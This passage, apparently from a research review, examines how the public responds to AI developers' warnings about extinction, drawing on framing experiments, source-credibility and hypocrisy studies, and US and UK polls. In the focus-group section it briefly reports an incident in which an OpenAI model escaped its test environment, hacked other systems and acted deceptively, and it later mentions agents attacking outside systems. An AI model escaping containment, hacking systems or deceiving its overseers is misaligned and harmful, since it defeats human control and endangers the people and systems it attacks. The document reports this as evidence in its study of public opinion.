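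Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be the same across groups.

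In February, participants rated how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that answers to this "capability" question mixed the likelihood of a harm with its size. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

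| What participants rated | Month and scale | Average difference | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
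| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point while the others don't change. This effect on credibility is modest, but readers saw only five headlines, and the result appeared in both experiments that used the five-point scale.

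The result on the ten-point scale is smaller and less certain than the one on the five-point scale. The rise of 0.31 covers about 3% of the ten-point scale's nine-step range, while the rise of 0.25 covers about 6% of the five-point scale's four-step range. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so about three would be expected to pass that test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Adjusting for this raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.25, well above the usual threshold. The headlines probably had a real effect, but one small enough to depend on how the question is asked.

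### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test Bender and Hanna's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms, which the editors of *Nature* also made in 2023. If such talk distracted the public, people who read the extinction headlines should have become less concerned about immediate harms. In six of the seven comparisons in the table, their concern rose instead, mostly by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. In the other, from May, it fell by 0.42, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger June sample. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

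This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to ordinary people's worries. But critics also claim that legislators, journalists and research funders neglect present harms, which an online survey cannot test. A committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject, even though a reader can easily worry about two things at once.

Participants rated the impact of existential outcomes, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of immediate harms. Few people can believe that human extinction would matter about as much as biased software, which suggests that participants did not take the questions entirely literally. They may have given a high rating to anything that sounded bad, or never pictured extinction.

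### Longer texts

People who read longer texts also change their views, though not always on the point the text was about. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects opinion, and found that it made little difference. They also had 97 of their 815 American participants read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

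Those readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The factors favoured a change by about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to catastrophic risk. The data mildly favoured no change in how much people blame developers when AI does harm.

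The finding about testing is tentative because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading. Everyone answered them in the same order, so the later questions may simply have invited gloomier answers. By contrast, they asked about AI's effect on society in the same words both times. If the loss of confidence in testing is real, a frightening text could make people doubt testing as well as AI. That would be a problem for Amodei, because the law he proposed in June 2026 depends on outside testing.

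### Two studies without control groups

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

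Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven bands, and the median moved from the band centred on 50% to the next one up.

People who were new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to establish much, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar result. AI experts who read articles about AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to show that the reading had any effect. These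 results are roughly what one would expect if people learn from arguments, since someone who has already heard an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. They also suggest that a developer's essay will change the minds of AI researchers less than those of people who seldom think about AI.

The Harvard audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched participants agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters asked the same question in 2023. People who choose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone are likely to be unusually open to the idea. The sample may have been skewed further because about half of the roughly 180 attendees did not complete both surveys, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less inclined to stay and fill in a form.

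Social pressure is a separate problem. People who are asked the same question again after an hour of argument can guess which answer the organisers hope for, and the speaker was one of the organisers. Anonymous polling reduces this pressure but cannot remove it. A control group that heard a talk on another subject would have helped to show how much people's answers change without the argument, but it would not fully show whether the remaining change came from persuasion or politeness.

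Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study by Alexia Georgiadis. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through a survey website and showed each group of 50 a news article or video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. Self-selection is less of a worry than in the Harvard study because her participants had not sought out a lecture on the subject. But this study also has no control group, since everyone saw a warning.

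Georgiadis also counted how many people showed an effect, but her method overstates how often the warnings worked. She counted anyone whose percentage went up as a success and anyone whose percentage went down as showing no effect. People often give different numbers when asked to guess a probability twice, so some would have counted as successes even after watching something unrelated to AI. The average is a better guide because random rises and falls tend to cancel out.

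### How long the effect lasts

None of these studies of AI warnings followed up with participants, so they don't show how long the new beliefs lasted. Experiments on other subjects give some idea of how fast persuasion fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the effect of the extinction headlines faded at the same rate, a rise of 0.25 would shrink to about 0.1 after a month.

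The decline can be much steeper. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders shifted opinion by an average of 7.3 percentage points. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the effect had fallen to 0.4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of AI persuaders had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A headline seems unlikely to have a more lasting effect than these conversations, in which the persuader answered the participant's own doubts.

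Outside an experiment, though, people may see warnings like Amodei's many times. Repetition might sustain or increase a small effect, or people might get used to the message and stop noticing it. An experiment can't show which of these happens if participants see a warning only once and answer questions right afterwards.

### Why people can believe a warning and do nothing

Amodei wanted policymakers to act, and changing beliefs may not be enough to achieve that. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk. In October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four messages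 at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth.

The method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Because the test had no control group, it cannot show whether the extinction messages made people more or less willing to act than seeing no message. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the overall score for mental health, and a badly chosen line about extinction could have lowered that theme's score too.

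The "existential risk" theme is also narrower than the dangers Amodei describes. Weapons of mass destruction were a separate theme, which did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Amodei's 2023 testimony about biological attacks fits that theme, while his warnings about unemployment fit the most effective one. If the ranking is right, his warnings about jobs may move more people to act than his warnings about human extinction.

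Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction did poorly. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal. And they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives, whereas any parent can imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot. The team took these ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. The first two don't fit well with the Zurich results, because if people rejected messages about extinction, the headlines should not have raised their ratings of the danger.

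A simpler explanation is that people act when they can see something to do. Someone who fears for her job can ask her representative to protect it, but someone who has just accepted that AI might end humanity may not know what to ask for, or may think she can't change the outcome. She might feel powerless because she believes AI is inevitable. If so, a warning's normalisation effect would help to explain why its credibility effect leads to so little action.

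A British trial found a similar result for extinction, but not for jobs. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a July 2026 blog post, reports that on an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The lab randomised and preregistered the trial, and also measured behaviour. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The lab's earlier funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, uses the term "mobilization gap" for concern that doesn't lead to participation.

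Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend that campaigners start with harms people already feel, then press for testing, audits and liability rules that would reduce catastrophic risk too. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But their strategy depends on public anger about chatbots and jobs leading to rules for frontier developers, and they concede that it might lead to little more than parental controls.

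### The missing speaker, and the missing question

Few of these experiments vary who gives the warning. Hoes and Gilardi compared topics, and Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages. One of Georgiadis's videos showed a warning from Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, but she did not show the same words from another speaker. Her study therefore cannot separate the effect of hearing from Musk from the effect of what he said.

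Researchers have also hardly ever asked whether companies should be building AI. An exception is an earlier American experiment by Brewer, Wilson and their colleagues, who asked about developing, funding and banning it. Some participants read a sentence about AI as social progress, and others read a "Pandora's box" sentence that mentioned the possible end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither. So a bare warning made AI slightly less acceptable, if it had any effect, which is the opposite of normalisation. But the warning reported only what "some say". It didn't suggest that the worried people were also building AI, or that others would build it if they stopped, and those are the parts of a developer's warning most likely to reassure people.

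## Experiments on who gives the warning

A source effect is the difference in persuasion when different speakers give the same message. If AI developers' warnings are unusually persuasive, they should worry people more than the same words from someone else. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on speakers in similar positions, such as a politician with ties to industry who wants strict pollution control, or a climate scientist who wastes energy at home.

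### Executives' warnings and a real incident

The most direct evidence comes from focus groups run by Engagious, an American company that tests political messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and in August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about it. Researchers can then see which sentences changed their reactions and ask them why.

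The first script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because the company heads Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had treated as conjecture seemed real to these participants.

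Engagious's tests suggest that an incident persuades people better than three executives do, plausibly because listeners can judge an incident for themselves but have to trust an executive's judgement when he gives a warning. Because Engagious removed the speakers and added the evidence at the same time, the tests don't show whether a professor would have done any better than the executives. A developer can also describe an incident, as Amodei did in September.

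Several other things changed between the rounds. The second script admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which tested better. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, and its summary gives the researchers' impressions without dial scores. Focus groups are also small. The result is a good reason to run an experiment, but it is weak evidence of how large the difference is.

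The gap between liberals and conservatives may have little to do with the executives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals now worry about this, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives is 44%, compared with 45% in 2023. Liberals in the July groups may have accepted the executives' warnings because they already agreed with them.

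Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included an emergency off switch and mandatory incident reporting. So people can still support rules even if a warning fails to convince them of catastrophic risk.

### What Americans think of the speakers

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% of adults had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Yet 73% of the same sample were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, a fear they share with AI executives.

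People can also distrust someone and still think he is sincere. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The two polls asked different people, about two weeks apart, but if both are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans think the executives' warnings are sincere and still have little or no trust in AI company leaders, which is close to Karpf's position on Amodei.

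Quinnipiac asked about the whole industry, including executives who dismiss the danger, so its result may understate trust in those who warn. The companies' reputations differ. In written answers to Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, several people praised Anthropic for its stance on military and surveillance uses, while Musk's company xAI and the defence contractor Palantir drew the most criticism. One respondent thought many AI companies were trying to do good but would cut corners on safety for profit. If these views of Anthropic and xAI are common, Engagious may have weakened Amodei's warning by putting it beside Musk's.

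Rivals have encouraged people to see Anthropic's warnings as marketing. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Altman called it "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company Middle East, and OpenAI soon released its own restricted-access security tool. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took this as either a public relations blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Commentators therefore disagreed about whether the warning hurt Anthropic, and so about whether it was a statement against interest.

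People who know less about AI may be more willing to listen to the people who build it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. One in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and university researchers were among the most trusted sources. The 15% who scored lowest on a test of knowledge about current AI trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. They were also the only group whose first choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI was the companies developing it.

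A developer's warning might make this group both more afraid and more willing to leave matters to the developer. But no one in the survey saw a warning. The group was also younger and less educated than the rest of the sample, so knowledge may not explain its trust in companies.

### Experiments that vary the speaker

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether a message's effect depends on who delivers it, using a sample of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read a message from either a scientist or a journalist saying that AI helps or harms the environment. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

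Ratings depended heavily on the content of the message and hardly at all on who delivered it. The negative message lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive message raised them by 20 to 21 points with either messenger. Among many other outcomes, the messenger detectably affected only people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge, which could easily be chance.

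Amodei's position may still matter, because the experiment compared two fairly neutral messengers. Neither sold AI or stood to lose from criticism of it, whereas the dispute over developers' warnings is about speakers with a large stake. The journalist was also reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, tested whether the source of a warning about AI changes how people respond to it. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on the social network Weibo that described a risk from AI. Zhang randomly varied the source of the post among AI companies, scientists, governments, traditional media, popular science commentators and AI itself. Participants rated the credibility of the information and their fear of AI, and they rated their trust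 in AI both before and after seeing the post. Zhang has published the design and raw data but no results.

With about 106 people per source, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences. The results also might not apply to the United States. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) cites a Stanford report in which over 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. People who are optimistic about AI may be more surprised by a company's warning and more inclined to trust the company.

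No published experiment appears to have varied whether the same extinction warning comes from an executive, an academic or a former employee. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* came closest. Its survey randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, a university researcher; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee; or Bill Joy, a software entrepreneur; or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. But the passages made different arguments in different styles, so any difference in their effects could come from the text or the author's name.

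### Speakers who say what listeners don't expect

In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an early experiment on how people judge statements that go against the speaker's interests. It concerned a small town in the American West whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the quick change. The experimenters varied what participants knew about his past and his audience. His past connected him to either industry or environmental groups, and his audience was either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

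*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) reports that the lawyer persuaded people more when his position went against his background or his audience's views. When he had an environmentalist past, people considered him sincere but thought his past had distorted his view of the facts. When he was addressing environmentalists, people thought he was insincere and was saying what his audience wanted to hear. Both suspicions made him less persuasive.

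This distinction helps to explain how people could think Amodei is sincere but not be persuaded by him. His warning should count for more with people who see him as a typical technology executive, because they expect him to praise AI. People who know that he has worried about superintelligence since 2013 expect the warning, and may treat him like the lawyer with the environmentalist past. The long record that Alexander cites as proof of Amodei's sincerity could therefore make him less persuasive. By the same reasoning, Jensen Huang might be the most persuasive person to warn about AI, because people don't expect him to.

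Wood then tested whether the effect also held for messages that people strongly disagreed with. She had 288 female students at the University of Massachusetts read two interviews with a fictional student, Jim H. In the first, he was strongly for or against unlimited freedom of speech, though a control group learned nothing about his views. In the second, he always took the opposite position to the reader's on restricting pornography on campus. For some readers this position followed from his views on free speech, and for others it clashed with them.

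Readers thought Jim less biased and more objective when his opinion clashed with his earlier views, and they were more likely to attribute it to the facts. They considered him equally sincere in both cases. Wood concluded that he was also more persuasive when his opinion was unexpected, whether he argued moderately or strongly. The evidence for this is weak, because the effect on readers' opinions just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither version of Jim was measurably more or less persuasive than the Jim whose background readers didn't know. She also reports the opposite effect in one sentence of her results, probably by mistake, since her discussion and the bias ratings agree with each other.

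Wood also found that people remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was unexpected. She suggests that once they had decided he was unbiased, they could accept his conclusion without studying his reasons. An earlier study by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite with topics that mattered more to students, such as their job prospects, so Wood's result may apply only when people don't care much about the issue. If it applies to AI, a surprising warning from a developer could raise people's fear without teaching them much about the danger.

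The comparison with AI developers fails in one important respect. According to Wood's theory, an unexpected statement persuades because listeners can explain it only by the facts. Jim had no obvious reason to depart from his principles, and the lawyer with industrial ties had little reason to attack industry. Amodei's commercial interests give listeners another explanation for his warnings, and the 26% of Americans who think such warnings are marketing would expect them from him.

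Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value used cars using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, and neutral sources, who also differed in how much they knew about cars. A source's bias affected the valuations more when the source was an expert. Birnbaum and Stegner explain this with a model in which people first correct an estimate for the source's bias and then combine it with what else they know.

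An example with invented numbers shows what this could mean for AI. Suppose a listener puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and a speaker tells her it is 40%. If she thinks he exaggerates, she corrects his figure to 20%, and if she thinks he plays the danger down, she corrects it to 60%. If he is an AI executive, she gives the corrected figure the same weight as her own and ends at 15% or 35%. If he is a taxi driver, she gives it only a tenth of the weight and ends at 11% or 15%. Her opinion of the speaker's motives therefore changes her final estimate by 20 percentage points for the executive and four for the driver. Axios points out that developers work with models weeks before the public sees them. The more weight listeners give a developer's warning because of this early access, the more their estimates will shift if they misjudge the developer's motives.

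### Speakers who don't follow their own advice

A developer who warns about AI but keeps building it also faces the charge of hypocrisy. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016), in *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility*, studied a similar charge against climate scientists. Participants imagined a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised the audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. In one version, somebody asked how much energy the researcher used at home. The researcher had either a modest, efficient house or a large one with a high energy bill. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher scored 0.55 on average and the wasteful one 0.00. Participants who heard about a wasteful researcher were also less inclined to save energy themselves.

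The same team repeated the test on 3,646 Americans in May 2017 (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*). This time the researcher gave the same personal advice and also recommended one of six government policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. The frugal researcher scored 0.51 for credibility and the wasteful one 0.07. Participants were also more likely to support the policy when the frugal researcher recommended it.

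The credibility scores somewhat exaggerate the loss of trust. Each score combines participants' answers to six statements, including one that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice. Participants who noticed his high energy bill would disagree with that statement even if they thought his climate science was excellent. Moving from strong agreement to strong disagreement on this statement lowers the score by 0.33, and the gap in the second experiment was 0.44. The drop in support for his policies is better evidence that hypocrisy weakens a message, because people could have backed a good policy regardless of who proposed it.

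If the result applies to AI, Amodei's warnings and his proposed law would both gain support if Anthropic stopped building AI. But his case differs from the wasteful researcher's in two ways. Listeners might judge a frontier developer more harshly because it helps to create the danger it describes, whereas one scientist's heating has no noticeable effect on the climate. They might also judge Amodei less harshly, because the researcher told people to do something he could easily have done himself, while Amodei asks for limits on every company and argues that stopping alone would achieve little. He more closely resembles a researcher who calls for a carbon tax, says nothing about personal habits and keeps his large house. Every researcher in these experiments gave advice about personal habits, so the experiments can't show whether such a person would lose credibility too.

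The fall in people's intentions to save energy could reflect either normalisation or a loss of credibility. Participants may have reasoned that if a climate expert kept a wasteful house, they could too, or they may have stopped believing his advice. The same ambiguity would arise if people became more relaxed about AI after a developer warned about it and then launched a new model.

Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) found that people who advocated solar panels were far more effective at getting others to adopt them if they had installed panels themselves. Installing panels suggests that the advocate expects them to be worth the money. Building powerful AI similarly suggests that a developer expects large benefits from it. By this logic, Anthropic's work on powerful AI should make Amodei's hopeful claims about medicine more believable and his warnings less so. The comparison is limited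 because a solar panel works for its owner whatever the neighbours do, whereas a developer's reasons for building AI may depend on its rivals.

Hypocrisy doesn't always do lasting damage to credibility. In a second experiment in 2019, Attari and colleagues found that a researcher with a large carbon footprint lost much less credibility if he had since reduced it. Anthropic has also made some changes, such as withholding Mythos from the public and delaying a training run. But it still builds frontier models and has said it will continue, whereas the researcher had changed the habit that people objected to.

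## Polls, searches and news coverage around major warnings

Outside an experiment, people hear a developer's warning alongside replies from rival executives and recent news about what AI systems have done. Pollsters can measure what people believe afterward, but without a control group they cannot prove that the warning caused a rise in fear. If opinion hardly changes after a warning that most people heard about, however, the warning probably had little effect, unless something reassuring happened at the same time.

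### Opinion after the 2023 warnings

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

Many of those who agreed probably thought extinction was unlikely. When Rethink Priorities asked in June for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15% and the most common was about 1%. The mean was 26% because some people gave very high numbers. Answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. Only about 13% put the probability at exactly zero in June, but when the same organisation offered a scale of verbal options in April, an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction "not at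 all likely".

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports how a new sample explained their answers in their own words. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, and many of them named climate change. Another 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet, and 8.8% thought people would always control it. One respondent remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that everyone was still here 39 years later.

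Rethink Priorities did not identify suspicion of the signatories as a theme, but respondents were judging a one-sentence statement, and many may not have known which executives had signed it. Their reasons also suggest that an executive who repeats that the danger is enormous might not change the mind of someone who thinks AI is still too weak to be dangerous, because the warning adds little new information. News that AI agents have escaped a test and hacked a company is direct evidence against that person's belief, and against the belief that people will always be in control. This may be why the incident did better than the executives in Engagious's focus groups.

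The extinction statement seems to have had little short-term effect on public opinion. Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects in mid-April and again in early June, after both Altman's Senate testimony and the statement. The share who answered "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen American from the June survey would be more worried than one from the April survey about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But this question could miss a change in belief, since people can decide that extinction is possible without worrying about it in their daily lives.

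YouGov has a more direct measure. Since 2023 it has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first figure comes from a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April, before Altman's testimony, the extinction statement and Amodei's testimony. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, concern was three points lower. A fall that small may mean nothing, but a lasting credibility effect would be expected to raise concern. The April figure may have been unusually high because an open letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by Elon Musk, had entered the news less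 than two weeks earlier.

Concern then dropped to 36% in a poll of 1,110 adults described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* It may have dropped because people forgot the 2023 warnings and got used to chatbots that did nothing very alarming. Amodei's hopeful essay on AI and medicine, published some weeks before the poll, is a less likely cause because few respondents can have read it.

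A YouGov (2025) survey of 1,112 adult citizens found that concern had recovered to 43% by June 2025. People had also become gloomier about AI in general. The share expecting it to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June, and more people were very concerned about deepfakes and dependence on technology. The rise in fear of extinction may therefore reflect a growing dislike of AI more than any argument about losing control of it.

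The share of employed Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Amodei had warned a month earlier that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs. The share might have fallen further without his warning, but there's no sign that the warning was shaping what most workers expected.

The largest change around the 2023 warnings was in British polling. YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% soon after the extinction statement, and no other cause rose over those last 15 months. Support for government contingency plans against AI threats rose by 20 points in about a year, to 64%. But ChatGPT also came out during that period. The share of Britons who expected human extinction in their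 lifetime did not rise.

### The warnings and polls of September 2026

The September warnings came after OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems over the summer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). In the argument that followed, Hubinger estimated the risk of extinction at more than 10%. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Altman and Musk endorsed his call for a slower pace.

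Six national polls followed within about three weeks. Public First, a London company, started the first for Politico on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, so all its respondents could have heard of the essay. The others came from CBS News with YouGov, Reuters with Ipsos, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC (a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation), and the *Economist* with YouGov. Their margins of error ranged from 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

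| Poll and dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause because AI is already "good enough", or continue because of the benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
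| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
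| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

Two of these polls also asked about AI's danger to humanity. In Politico's poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

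The Politico figures show that many Americans shared the executives' fear just after the essay. Because the poll was taken only once, it cannot show whether they had held the same view in August. It therefore doesn't establish Landymore's conclusion that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

People can also fear AI and accept it. Since 63% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Some may have been undecided. Others may have thought that the benefits were worth the danger or that a pause would achieve nothing, and a normalisation effect would strengthen both beliefs.

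### Why support for a slowdown ranged from 55% to 77%

Depending on the poll, 55% to 77% of people wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast, excluding Politico's stricter question about a pause. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives their exact wording.

CBS and Quinnipiac both asked what companies should do and offered four options, from stopping to speeding up. CBS gave no reason or end date for stopping or slowing down, and 55% chose one of those two options. Quinnipiac proposed stopping or slowing down only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 77% chose one of the two. The share choosing to stop was 12% in CBS's poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's wording implies that the systems are unsafe to build at the current speed, and it makes a stop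 sound temporary. The pollsters also recruited people differently and worked a week apart, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

Quinnipiac's 77% is therefore weak evidence that Americans object to building powerful AI. Someone who wants companies to wait for a safety check may be happy for them to continue once they pass it, and the law Amodei proposed in June would work in much the same way. CBS's result is also close to Amodei's position, since far more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it. They may have got the idea from him, but people who are unsure often prefer a middle option, so many would probably have chosen it anyway.

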